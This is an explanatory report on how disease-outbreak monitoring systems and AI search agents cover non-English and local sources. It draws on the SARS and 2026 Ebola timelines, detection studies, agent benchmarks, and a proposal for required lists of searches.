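Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) began in 1997 as a prototype, developed with the World Health Organization (WHO), that searched news in English and French. *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN)* (Mawudeku and Blench, 2005) describes the multilingual version that replaced it in 2004. Every 15 minutes, the software ran standing searches on two commercial news services and gave each article a relevance score based on its keywords. It published high-scoring articles to subscribers at once, emailed the most relevant ones as alerts, and discarded the lowest-scoring ones. Analysts decided what to do with the articles in between and checked the discarded ones for mistakes.

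The software translated foreign articles into English, and analysts corrected the results just enough to make them understandable. *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN)*, a slide presentation (Blench, 2005), gives two examples of why corrections were needed. The translation of an Arabic headline about an unknown fever left out the two deaths, and the injured bats in an English rabies alert became baseball bats in Spanish.

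Keyword lists also have to include the words that local reporters use. Blench notes that Russian has both a formal and a colloquial word for anthrax, and that Chinese has alternative terms for tuberculosis and chickenpox. An agent that translates "anthrax" into Russian will probably search for the formal word and miss articles that use the colloquial one.

Three other systems work differently from GPHIN:

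| System | Since | Main sources | Who filters the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMED | 1994 | News, official reports, local observers | Expert moderators |
| HealthMap | 2006 | Google News and other open feeds, ProMED, WHO | Software, with a daily check by a person |
| EIOS (Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources) | 2017 | Over 13,000 news sites and other sources | Software, then analysts at each agency |

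ProMED emails its reports to subscribers. It had about 80,000 of them, according to *Considerations for an Individual-Level Population Notification System for Pandemic Response*. HealthMap puts its reports on a public map. EIOS, which WHO leads, lets each agency choose its own topics, sources and languages. When Afghanistan adopted EIOS, staff translated the keywords into Pashto and Dari and identified local news sites and social media accounts to add, according to *Strengthening event-based surveillance (EBS)*.

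These systems find possible outbreaks but can't confirm them. WHO does that by asking health authorities in the country concerned. According to Blench's preliminary figures, WHO had verified 384 of the 513 events it followed between January 2004 and June 2005.

### SARS: 55 days between the Chinese and English reports

SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease, emerged in Guangdong province in southern China in November 2002. The timeline below combines Mawudeku and Blench's account with WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003) and *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (2004), an article by two WHO officials, Heymann and Rodier.

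| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2002 | The first known case occurs in the city of Foshan |
| 27 November | GPHIN collects Chinese-language reports of an unusual outbreak in Guangdong |
| 5 and 11 December | WHO asks the Chinese authorities for information |
| 12 December | WHO receives data showing normal seasonal influenza |
| 21 January 2003 | The first English-language report appears |
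| 11 February | China's health ministry reports about 300 cases and five deaths to WHO |
| 12 March | WHO issues a global alert |

The English report came 55 days after the Chinese ones. It was a financial story about a drug company whose antiviral sales had risen in Guangdong because of the outbreak, so someone searching English news for an epidemic could easily have overlooked it.

GPHIN had begun monitoring Chinese news by then, but its software could display only English and French. Analysts therefore translated only the titles of selected articles and emailed them to users with the Chinese originals. In *SARS and Population Health Technology*, Eysenbach (2003) wrote that GPHIN had not yet implemented Chinese, which seems true of the software but not of the analysts' work.

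WHO acted on the early reports, putting its influenza network on alert in late November and contacting China within eight days of GPHIN's find. China replied with data on 23 influenza viruses, all but one of them type B, and reported a normal number of cases for the season. Heymann and Rodier describe this reply as reassuring. Later investigations suggested that influenza and SARS had been spreading in Guangdong at the same time, a possibility the influenza data couldn't rule out.

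The November articles may not have been about SARS. Heymann and Rodier describe them as reports of influenza, and Blench's timeline labels them "suggestive of an atypical event (SARS?)". If they described symptoms that didn't fit influenza, full translations might have led WHO to ask a better question in December.

WHO's global alert came 105 days after GPHIN collected the first Chinese reports and 50 days after the first English one. The Chinese reports thus gave WHO a head start of almost two months, but the reassuring reply used it up. (Mawudeku and Blench date WHO's first public report to 25 February, but WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003) carried a notice about the 305 cases on 12 February.)

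### COVID-19 and the 2026 Ebola outbreak

The gap between Chinese and English reports was much shorter at the start of COVID-19. On 30 December 2019, a colleague in Taiwan sent a ProMED moderator a Chinese-language social media report about an outbreak in Wuhan. GPHIN, which by then had full access to Chinese news, detected the outbreak the same day in the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021). Health Canada (2021) instead traces the first report to the news agency Agence France-Presse that evening. The review panel found no evidence that GPHIN could have detected it earlier. An agent searching only in English could also have found the outbreak that day.

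In the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the main obstacle to detection was laboratory testing. On 5 May, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, in the north-eastern province of Ituri, where four health workers had died within four days, according to WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). Local reports already put the death toll at around 50, according to Newsday (2026). The first samples tested negative because the provincial laboratory's standard Ebola test can't detect the rare Bundibugyo virus, which the national laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed on 15 May. Investigators later traced the start of the outbreak to February, and by August there were 4,200 confirmed cases and over 1,900 deaths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

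In *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026) list four other reports of similar illness in the region. Their monitoring programme, BEACON, which draws on local media and on provincial and national authorities, had published all four before the outbreak was confirmed.

| Date | Place | What BEACON reported | Outcome made public |
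|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Beni, North Kivu, DR Congo | One suspected Ebola case | No laboratory result |
| 10 March | Kasaï province, DR Congo | One death, others with similar symptoms | No official result; unofficially negative for Ebola |
| 30 March | Mpanda, Burundi | A cluster of 35 illnesses and five deaths | Negative for over 200 pathogens |
| 22 April | Kapoeta East, South Sudan | Three suspected cases | Negative for Ebola and three other viruses |

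Bhadelia and colleagues say that nobody published an explanation for any of these four cases. They don't claim that the cases belonged to the same outbreak, and Kasaï is far from the others. They run BEACON, so they have an interest in showing that its early reports matter.

If someone had asked an AI agent in April whether there was Ebola in eastern Congo, "no confirmed cases" would have been accurate but misleading. A better answer would have mentioned the suspected case in Beni, its date, and the lack of a public test result. The agent would have had to find the original report and notice that no follow-up existed.

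### How much other languages add

The most direct measurement comes from *Towards cross-lingual alerting for bursty epidemic events* (Collier, 2011). Collier used BioCaster, an automated system that translated news from 12 languages into English and counted reports of each disease in each country. He followed 16 outbreaks between January and May 2010, first with English news only and then with all 13 languages. Five statistical rules raised an alarm when the day's count was unusually high against a recent seven-day baseline.

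The reference list was 153 ProMED reports on these outbreaks. An alarm counted as correct if it came on the day of a ProMED report or up to seven days before. In each cell below, the first figure is for English only and the second for all languages.

| Alarm rule | ProMED reports anticipated or matched | Days of warning | Correct share of alarms | Alarms per 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-statistic | 67% → 87% | 4.0 → 5.3 | 45% → 45% | 16.2 → 26.6 |
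| C3 | 52% → 67% | 3.2 → 4.0 | 54% → 48% | 7.6 → 12.0 |
| W2 | 42% → 55% | 3.1 → 3.7 | 59% → 52% | 5.2 → 10.6 |
| C2 | 42% → 54% | 3.1 → 3.7 | 57% → 49% | 5.1 → 7.1 |
| EWMA | 44% → 48% | 3.0 → 3.7 | 51% → 44% | 6.5 → 7.8 |

Every rule caught more outbreak reports with the added languages, and caught them 0.6 to 1.3 days earlier on average. The time gained is small next to the 55 days for SARS, but it matters if agencies want to respond quickly. WHO aims for every country to be able to detect new threats within 24 hours by 2030 (WHO, 2026).

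The seven-day limit excludes some longer lead times. On 4 March 2010, Angola's state news agency reported eight cholera deaths in Namibe province. BioCaster found a Spanish version two days later, and ProMED cited the original report on 19 March. BioCaster was 13 days ahead of ProMED, but the test counted its alarm as false because it came too early. ProMED also misses some outbreaks, and an alarm about one of those would count as false too. Tests based on conflict event data have the same problem when their reference lists are incomplete.

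The additional languages mostly brought more reports of outbreaks that English news already covered well. Collier suggests that they may add more below the national level, but his study didn't test this. An agent researching Kurigram, a district in Bangladesh, would need them at that level.

*Factors Influencing Performance of Internet-Based Biosurveillance Systems* compared six monitoring systems and traced 472 early signals of 86 disease events to their first source. English sources supplied 53% of the signals, Spanish 15%, French 11% and other languages 20%. Almost half of the signals therefore began in a language other than English, though some of those events may also have had English reports. Together, the systems detected 84 of the 86 events before a French public health bulletin published them, but only 30 were detected that early by all six. Using several systems is therefore safer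 than using one, although they reuse some of each other's signals, and one system got 49% of its signals from the other five.

A monitoring system can cover a language and still miss places where people speak it. *Low-Cost National Media-Based Surveillance System for Public Health Events, Bangladesh* describes a programme that scanned Bengali and English newspapers and found outbreaks that officials might not otherwise have investigated. But the programme used only newspapers available in Dhaka, so it left out some that circulated only locally.

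Even a monitoring system that searches in many languages can have gaps in a particular country. EPIWATCH searches in 45 languages, but for Nigeria it used only English, French and Arabic, according to *Early Detection and Surveillance of Infectious Disease Outbreaks in Nigeria*. The researchers therefore tried adding search terms in Nigerian Pidgin.

### False alarms and analysts' time

More languages also bring more false alarms. With the C3 rule, which Collier considered the best balance, the system caught about 23 more of the 153 ProMED reports but raised about 43 more false alarms, judging by his percentages. An analyst would have had to check roughly two extra false alarms for each additional report.

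Many of the misleading articles are about disease but not about a new outbreak. In a sample of 274 English articles that BioCaster had accepted, about 30% fell just short of Collier's definition of an outbreak report. They included articles about vaccination campaigns, health advice and past epidemics.

Such articles can also hide a real outbreak. In March 2010, Spanish-language reports of a cholera prevention campaign in Angola set off a false alarm and raised the average number of reports, so real warning signs a few days later no longer stood out.

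For example (the numbers are invented), suppose a rule raises an alarm when the day's count is more than one standard deviation above the average of a seven-day baseline. If English news had one cholera report during that week, the limit is about 0.5, so three reports today would set off an alarm. If the week also had 11 Spanish articles about a prevention campaign, six on one day and five on the next, the limit rises to about 4, and the same three reports no longer set off an alarm. Collier pooled all the languages into one count. A separate count for each language might have avoided this problem, but with more alarms to check.

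Even with good software, people have to read a lot. In 2003, GPHIN picked up more than 18,000 items a day, of which about 200 merited further analysis by WHO. At one minute each, a single day's items would take an analyst 300 hours.

### What language models do in these systems

Language models are well suited to sorting thousands of translated articles. WHO launched a new version of EIOS with AI functions in October 2025, and over 110 countries use the system, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. WHO also plans to have AI write summaries.

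AI can add sources that a text search would miss. Morgan (2025) describes a project covering South Sudan and Tanzania that uses speech recognition adapted for African languages to transcribe FM and online radio broadcasts, then feeds the transcripts into EIOS. Where people get their news mainly from the radio, this could help more than a better search engine.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how well language models recognise outbreak reports in different languages. The closest study is *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025), which tested a two-step system on news about disasters and terrorist attacks. The system first filters articles with a separate keyword list for each language. A language model then reads the title and first three sentences of each remaining article and answers a question in English about whether it covers a particular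 event. This second step worked well for Spanish and French without changes.

That result may not hold for Hausa or Bengali. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) found that models understand some languages better than others. A useful test would give a model the same outbreak reports in several languages, mixed with articles about vaccination campaigns, and count how many outbreak reports it rejected in each language. Reading only the first three sentences could also cause a model to miss deaths that a local newspaper mentions further down.

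### A fixed feed and a free search

People chose which languages EIOS and GPHIN search when they set up the sources and keywords, so a language model that filters the resulting articles doesn't make that choice. A search agent chooses its search languages anew for each question.

Suppose cholera follows the flood in Kurigram and a Bengali weekly reports four deaths. If the weekly is on a feed's source list and the feed's keywords include the local words for severe diarrhoea, the article arrives whether or not anyone has asked about Bangladesh. The model may still misread and discard it, but an analyst can check a sample of the discarded articles, as GPHIN's analysts did. If a health official instead asks an agent in English about outbreaks in Bangladesh, the agent may not search in Bengali. If it doesn't, the article won't be among those it discarded, so checking them won't reveal the omission.

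Lu and colleagues' agents did far better when they received the translated documents than when they had to search for them. A real feed would probably give agents a smaller advantage over free search, because it is full of irrelevant articles.

A fixed feed has blind spots too. *Landscape of international event-based biosurveillance* lists nine languages for GPHIN, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately, and Bengali is not among them. Feeds can also lose sources. In 2025, EIOS told its users that new ProMED reports no longer reached the system because ProMED had started charging for subscriptions, and it asked them to suggest other sources. Those users at least knew what was missing, but an agent's user seldom learns that the agent has stopped searching in a language or that a newspaper has disappeared from its search index.

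Consistent searching matters especially for spotting trends, because alarm rules like Collier's compare today's count with last week's. If an agent searches in Bengali on Tuesday but not on Monday, the number of reports from Bangladesh may jump even though nothing has changed there. A week with few reports could mean that there were no outbreaks or that the agent searched only in English.

Free search is more useful for following up a report. A feed that matches keywords can deliver the first article about a suspected case, but it can't notice that a test result is overdue and search for it. After BEACON reported the suspected Ebola case in Beni on 9 March, an agent could have searched every few days for the laboratory result, the health zone's bulletins and similar cases nearby. It would have needed instructions to search in French and Swahili each time and to record each search that found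 nothing. A query pack could supply the language instructions.

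## Comparing policies and tracking AI incidents across countries

An analyst comparing laws may never learn about a missed rule, whereas a health agency that misses the first report of an outbreak will usually hear about it later because the disease spreads. When an agent finds no document, the analyst may conclude that the country has no policy. If that is wrong, the error can stay in a table for years.

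### A hypothetical ten-country comparison

Suppose an analyst asks an agent which of ten countries require employers to tell job applicants when software screens their applications. Six do, four through a national law and two through provincial rules that the provinces publish only in their official gazettes.

| Number of countries | Actual situation | What the agent finds | Entry in the agent's table |
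|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | National law | The law | Rule |
| 2 | Provincial rule, published only in a gazette | Nothing | No rule |
| 3 | No rule | Nothing | No rule |
| 1 | No rule, as the labour ministry has confirmed | The ministry's statement | No rule |

The agent reports that four of the ten countries have a rule. Of the other six, it found evidence that one has no rule and found nothing either way for five. It can therefore conclude only that between four and nine of the countries have a rule.

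The analyst may then ask whether such rules work. Suppose a survey covers each country's largest city, where the provincial rules also apply. In cities with a rule, 60% of applicants say their employer told them about the software, compared with 20% in cities without one, a true difference of 40 points. But the agent's table lists two of the cities with a rule under "no rule", along with the four that have none. This raises that group's average to (2 × 60 + 4 × 20) / 6, or about 33%, and reduces the apparent difference to 27 points.

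An agent is most likely to miss rules in countries that leave them to the provinces, so an analyst relying on it might conclude that federal countries regulate less. Even if the agent finds a provincial gazette, it could mistake one province's rule for national law and overstate how much the country regulates.

### How agents did on official data from 67 countries

Few tests resemble this kind of work. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes one, called DeepSynth. Sixteen experts wrote its 120 tasks, based on official data covering 67 countries. In one task, an agent must work out which countries outside ASEAN, a group of Southeast Asian states, sent at least 95% as many visitors to Singapore in 2023 as in 2019, and why most of the visitors came. Each task took about five and a half hours to write, and a second person had to reach the same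 answer independently.

The answers consist of pairs, such as a country and its percentage. Precision P is the share of the agent's pairs that are right, and recall R is the share of the correct pairs that the agent gave. The main score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct answer has ten pairs and an agent gives eight, of which two are right, precision is 25%, recall is 20% and F1 is about 22%.

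The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 of 8.97% and got three of the 120 tasks completely right. GPT-5.2-Pro scored 8.70% without using any tools. When a language model graded the answers and accepted small differences in numbers, o3-deep-research's score rose to 17.5%.

Paul and colleagues give F1 scores by region for four systems. The numbers of tasks below come from their percentages, and a task can count towards more than one region.

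| Region | Tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | smolagents | o3-deep-research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| South America | 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| North America | 14 | 4.7 | 12.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Asia | 35 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 11.9 | 12.7 |
| Europe | 46 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Oceania | 13 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 24.0 | 14.4 |

They conclude from the zeros for Africa that the models have strong geographical biases, which is plausible, but ten tasks are too few to establish it. A system that typically scores above zero on one such task in ten would still have a 35% chance of scoring zero on all ten (0.9¹⁰). Four systems all scoring zero would be much less likely if their results were independent, but they faced the same ten tasks, which may just have been harder. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no web search, so their zeros reflect what they learned in training.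 Only the other two systems' zeros concern finding sources.

The benchmark may also make African data look easier to find than it is. The experts dropped any source that required a login or contradicted other verified figures. Tasks couldn't include a statistic that a ministry publishes only on paper or that two ministries disagree about.

In an analysis of 32 tasks that OWL, an open-source agent running on GPT-4.1, failed, the agent didn't reach the right source in 15 and drew the wrong conclusion from the right source in 16. Some tasks had more than one kind of error. Better search alone would therefore leave many errors. Planning also mattered. When the researchers gave smolagents with GPT-4.1 the steps for each task, but not the intermediate answers, its score rose from 3.75% to 10.50%.

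Results also varied a lot between runs. On a smaller set of tasks, smolagents got about 25% right counting the best of five attempts, but only 5% counting the most common answer. An analyst who ran the ten-country comparison twice might get two different lists.

All four systems in the regional table date from 2025, and current agents would probably score much higher. The gap between regions might not close, though, because even a better model can't read sources that aren't online.

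### Reports with few errors and large gaps

An agent's report can contain few false statements and still leave out important sources. In *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025) asked the deep research tools of OpenAI and Google to survey research on language technology for Ethiopian, Nigerian and Kenyan languages. (Deep research tools are search agents that spend several minutes or more on a long report.) Human researchers had already written such surveys for all three countries. Three of the paper's authors used these surveys as a reference to rate the tools' reports from 0 to 5.

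Both tools were below average at identifying the most valuable research, and Google's was worse. The reviewers found better choices, more recent work and broader coverage with an ordinary Google search, but they didn't find much misinformation in the tools' output. The tools relied mostly on existing surveys and summaries instead of the original papers, which may be why they missed recent work, since a survey can't include papers published after it.

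Most papers in this field are in English, so language alone is unlikely to explain the gaps. A search that favours well-known pages will tend to miss a workshop paper on a Kenyan language, even if the paper is in English.

The test was very small, and the tools were early versions from the first months of 2025. One author had also led the Ethiopian survey used as a reference. The ratings are therefore a reason to check such reports for missing work, but they don't measure how much current tools miss.

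### What policy analysts at the OECD found

For its paper *Exploring the use of LLMs in policy tasks* (2024), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, interviewed seven of its AI policy analysts about their research. The analysts used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to explore a topic or summarise long documents, then checked the results against Google Search and OECD documents. They avoided the tools for detailed policy comparisons, mainly because the models sometimes made things up. The analysts also had trouble picking out relevant sources from a large volume of material, much of it not in English.

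Cross-checking works well for catching invented sources, because an analyst can check whether each one exists, but less well for catching omissions. Looking up the four laws in the agent's ten-country table would confirm all four but would not turn up the two missing provincial rules.

The OECD built a tool, AI Recap, which searches a fixed collection of policy documents from 71 countries and territories and shows each answer beside the original page. In a test with 12 analysts, 75% answered correctly with AI Recap and 58% with Google Search or ChatGPT, a difference of two people. The questions the OECD lists concern Canada, Britain, the United States and regulation in general, so the test didn't show how well the tool works for countries with fewer English documents.

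A separate test of the search component covered more countries. The search ranked the correct document first for 73% of questions about documents from the United States, Britain and the EU, but for only 57% of questions about a more geographically diverse set. The OECD takes this as a sign that the tool is less reliable for non-Western countries.

The comparison is imperfect because the developers used the first set of questions to choose their search method, which usually makes results on that set look better. For questions about the OECD's own reports, most of which are in English, the correct document came first only 35% of the time. Something other than geography must therefore affect the results a great deal, perhaps how similar the documents are.

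A fixed collection also has gaps. OECD staff and national contact points submit the policies, mainly in English. The provincial rules in the ten-country example would be included only if a contact point in the capital knew about them and thought them worth submitting. An analyst can at least ask the contact point what the country's entry leaves out.

### Documents that agents can't open

Even an agent that searches in the right language may be unable to read what it finds. Many older gazettes are online only as scanned images, so software has to recognise the letters before anyone can search the text. In the OECD's tests on 18 policy documents, recognising the letters took almost 500 times as long as the method the OECD chose for ordinary PDFs. That method doesn't read text in images, and the OECD's system discards files without any text as corrupt, so it would probably discard a scanned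 gazette. An analyst searching the collection wouldn't know that the file had been discarded.

Official databases are another obstacle. A statistics office may provide its figures through a form in which the visitor picks a district, a year and a subject. The page with the answer doesn't exist until someone fills in the form, so a crawler that only follows links can't reach it. Paul and colleagues describe a run in which OWL found the right website but couldn't operate its database.

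Some government websites, including some Chinese ones, also refuse connections from abroad. An agent opens pages from its provider's servers rather than the user's computer, so a site could block the agent even when the user is in the country and could open it. The agent may see only a timeout, which looks much the same as a temporary outage. If the search results still list the decree's title, the agent can report that the document exists but that it couldn't open it, and a colleague in the country could then fetch it.

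These obstacles need different solutions, so it helps if an agent records why it failed. For example, translating the query into Chinese will not fix a blocked connection, and using a server in China will not help the agent read a scanned document.

### Counting AI incidents

Governments and researchers also want to know where AI systems cause harm. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draws on news reports, while the AI Incident Database, another public collection, takes reports that people submit. Like the conflict datasets, both can record only what someone noticed and wrote about.

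AI incidents are also hard to track because the people affected may not know that AI was involved. A family that loses its food aid after software flags the family as fraudulent may get a letter that doesn't mention the software. A local reporter could cover the case in detail and still describe it as a mistake by the welfare office. A keyword search for "artificial intelligence" would then miss the article, even with a good translation.

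Here is how this could distort a comparison, with invented numbers. Two countries each have 100 cases in which AI software harms someone.

| Stage | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Someone learns that AI was involved | 60 | 20 |
| A news outlet reports it | 30 | 5 |
| The database records it | 24 | 2 |

Country A has twelve times as many entries in the database as Country B, although the same number of people suffered harm in each. An agent asked about AI incidents in Country B might cite the database and conclude that they are rare there, which would be worse than finding nothing because the answer would have a respectable source.

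A low count can also be accurate. Country B may use fewer AI systems, or use them for less risky purposes. And a country that makes companies report serious incidents will have more entries than one that doesn't, even if its systems are safer.

Comparing incidents by severity, as Weidmann did for attacks in Africa, could help to distinguish these explanations. If Country A had twelve times as many minor incidents as Country B but about the same number of deaths, poor reporting would be the more likely explanation for the gap. If it also had twelve times as many deaths, a real difference in how much AI the countries use would be more plausible. This only works if there are enough deaths to compare and the two countries use AI for similar things.

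Court judgments, complaints to a data protection authority and an ombudsman's case files would be better still, because they don't depend on whether a journalist took an interest. Many are in the local language, and some exist only at the state or provincial level, so an agent that misses provincial gazettes will probably miss these records too.

### Data centres in local files

Local records can also show where companies are building computing capacity for AI. A data centre usually needs planning permission, a grid connection, a water supply and often a permit for its backup generators. Much of this paperwork goes through a county, district or regional utility, sometimes long before the company announces the project.

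Suppose a company applies to a rural county for a permit to run 40 diesel generators of 2.5 megawatts each at a data centre. Together they could supply 100 megawatts. If they back up the whole site and a few are spares, the data centre will use somewhat less than that. A researcher can therefore estimate the site's size from the permit, which may not be possible from a press release about "a major investment".

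An agent that searches for the AI company's name plus "data centre" could easily miss the permit, because the applicant may be a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name and the form may describe the building as a warehouse or an industrial facility. The agent would do better to start with the county's list of recent applications, look for unusually large generators or power connections, and then find out who owns the applicant. ChatGPT often uses council websites for British towns, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it can work through a list of applications.

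### What EU law requires of ChatGPT

Outsiders have had to rely on donated conversations, companies' tracking data and repeated test questions to study the search systems themselves. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, may soon give them more information. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission lists ChatGPT at 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, compared with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Bing.

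The European Commission considers ChatGPT a hybrid service and counts it as a search engine because one way it can answer users' prompts is by searching the web. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. As of 6 November, the Commission had not published the full decision.

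OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year and take reasonable measures against them. The law's text, published by the Council of the European Union, lists among these risks negative effects on fundamental rights, including the freedom and pluralism of the media. Each assessment must also consider "specific regional or linguistic aspects", including those specific to one member state. An independent auditor must check every year whether the company has met its obligations.

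OpenAI must also assess the risks before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The May 2026 model change, which coincided with a sharp shift in ChatGPT's citations for German prompts, might have required such an assessment if the duty had already applied.

These provisions do not require a search engine to cite a minimum share of local sources. Poor coverage of Estonian newspapers, for example, might count as a systemic risk to media pluralism, depending on how the provisions are interpreted. OpenAI could argue that users remain free to read those newspapers, while a critic could respond that people who get their answer from ChatGPT may never do so. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins to supervise the service.

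In *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law reviewed companies' risk assessments for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. One of the main gaps it identified is that the companies paid too little attention to the EU's different regions and languages. The reports are each over 100 pages long but often lack the figures a reader would need to check their claims.

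A single figure for all languages can hide a serious problem in a less common one. TikTok, for example, reported that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate across all EU languages. Suppose such a figure is an average over all posts, and 2% of posts are in a language for which accuracy is only 60%. If accuracy for the rest is 99%, the average is still 98.2%. Readers would learn little about local sources from OpenAI's assessment unless it gave separate figures for each language and country.

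### Getting data from OpenAI

The law also lets researchers request data, including data that isn't public. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants for non-public data must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The marketing companies that produced much of the current evidence on ChatGPT's searches would presumably not qualify.

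A useful request would cover a sample of searches, with personal details removed. For each search, researchers would need the language of the question, the user's country, the background queries, the pages returned, and the pages ChatGPT opened and cited. They could then see, for example, at which step Estonian sources drop out. To detect pages missing from the search index, they would also need their own list of Estonian reports.

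The research must concern systemic risks in the EU. A study of how ChatGPT answers questions in Portugal about Portuguese elections would easily qualify, but a study of ChatGPT in Brazil, or of an analyst in London looking for school closures in Kurigram, probably wouldn't. Researchers may be able to learn something about such cases indirectly if they can connect the project to a risk in the EU, for instance by studying Bengali speakers in Italy who ask about events in Bangladesh.

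Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on these requests because OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, as its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains. The regulator has 80 working days to respond and can take longer if it gives a reason. A researcher who applied at the start of January 2027 might wait until late April for a decision. OpenAI could then ask for changes to the request, though commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes significant legal, technical and organisational barriers to research under these rules, so the first detailed results on ChatGPT's searches may take considerably longer.

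## Required lists of searches and other remedies

OpenAI's search data may take months to reach researchers, but anyone who uses a search agent can already tell it which searches to run. A query pack is a fixed list of searches, by language, place and type of source, that an agent must run and log before it answers. The analyst then decides which languages and sources the agent searches.

For Kurigram, a pack could require searches in Bengali that name the district office, which would improve the query and perhaps the notice's ranking. But the pack can't help if the search engine has never stored the notice.

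Lawyers and medical researchers have long searched to a similar standard. *Improving Completeness in Deep Research Agents through Targeted Enrichment* (Wonnink, 2026) describes legal searches that aim to find 95–100% of the relevant documents. Medical reviewers search several databases because journals publish some results more readily than others.

### A pack for a dam failure in Minas Gerais

Suppose that B3, a dam holding back mining waste, fails above Pedra Clara, an invented municipality in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. An analyst abroad wants to know how many people are missing, who ordered the evacuation and whether anyone had warned about the dam. The pack could have six searches:

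| Source | Search | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Any report naming the municipality | rompimento barragem B3 "Pedra Clara" MG | Other names for the dam, villages affected |
| Civil defence bulletins | "Defesa Civil" boletim barragem "Pedra Clara" | Numbers of missing and evacuated people |
| Official gazette | "diário oficial" decreto "situação de emergência" "Pedra Clara" | The text of the emergency decree |
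| Prosecutors | "Ministério Público" inquérito barragem "Pedra Clara" | Earlier warnings and investigations |
| Local newspaper | jornal "Pedra Clara" barragem moradores desaparecidos | Residents' accounts, names of the missing |
| Miners' union | sindicato mineração "Pedra Clara" barragem terceirizados | Contract workers left off the company's list |

Every search includes the municipality's name, because searching in Portuguese doesn't guarantee local results. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, found that questions in Spanish most often led to Spanish-language pages on US government websites. Without the name, the searches above could return pages about a different dam.

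Each search also needs alternative words, because a company might call the failure a leak (*vazamento*) while the newspaper calls it a collapse (*rompimento*). The keyword lists of disease-monitoring systems include alternatives for the same reason. The first searches should avoid words like "negligence", which would favour pages that already blame someone. Wonnink's research agent tended to adapt its argument to the wording of the question.

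The agent then logs what each search found:

| Search | Results | Pages opened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil defence | 9 | 3 | Bulletin reporting 14 people missing |
| Official gazette | 6 | 2 | Decree listed, but the file would not open |
| Prosecutors | 8 | 4 | Reports about other dams, nothing about B3 |
| Union | 0 | 0 | Nothing, even after a second search with different words |

The answer cites no decree, prosecutor or union, but the log lets the analyst follow up by asking a colleague in Brazil to open the decree and by phoning the union. The union may have published a statement even though the search engine returned nothing.

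The agent also needs a rule for when to stop, such as this one:

1. Run all six searches and open the most relevant results of each.
2. If a search finds nothing relevant, try again once with different words.
3. Search for any new names that turn up, such as the dam's owner or a flooded village.
4. Stop when five searches in a row add no relevant document, or after 30 searches in total.
5. Tell the user which types of source are still missing.

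The limits of five and 30 are guesses that testing could improve. The rule also has to let the agent finish without finding everything. A prompt printed in *DAGent* (2026), a paper on planning for research agents, requires the agent to keep researching while any item on its checklist is unconfirmed, and to assume that it can find an answer. That assumption is reasonable for a benchmark question with a known answer, but the miners' union may have published nothing. An agent that assumes otherwise could waste its remaining searches or accept a weak source.

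### No published trial of a query pack

Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of a query pack for AI agents, whether under that name or as "required searches", a "coverage checklist" or a "search protocol". Some research systems have instructions that resemble a query pack. The prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for example, requires an agent to run several rounds of searches with different keywords and perspectives, but an agent could do that while searching only in English.

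However, researchers have tested parts of the idea in systems that reserve places for each language, search in two languages at once, or plan what to cover before they start.

### Reserving places for each language

*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes the first year of RAGTIME, a competition in writing reports from multilingual news. RAGTIME is part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards agency NIST. The organisers collected just over a million news articles in each of Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Systems received requests in English and had to write English reports with citations, of up to 2,000 or 10,000 characters.

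For each request, assessors who could read the languages wrote an average of 16 questions that a good report should answer. Coverage is the share of these questions that a report answers with properly supported citations. When people judged the short reports, the best system's coverage was only 23.2%, partly because the 2,000-character limit leaves room for only about 300 words. An automatic grader gave higher scores, with the best short reports at 50.0%.

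One system that used only the English articles had a human-judged coverage of 15.2%, higher than 17 of the 47 multilingual entries. The systems differed in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra languages. But it shows that giving a system articles in four languages doesn't guarantee a fuller report.

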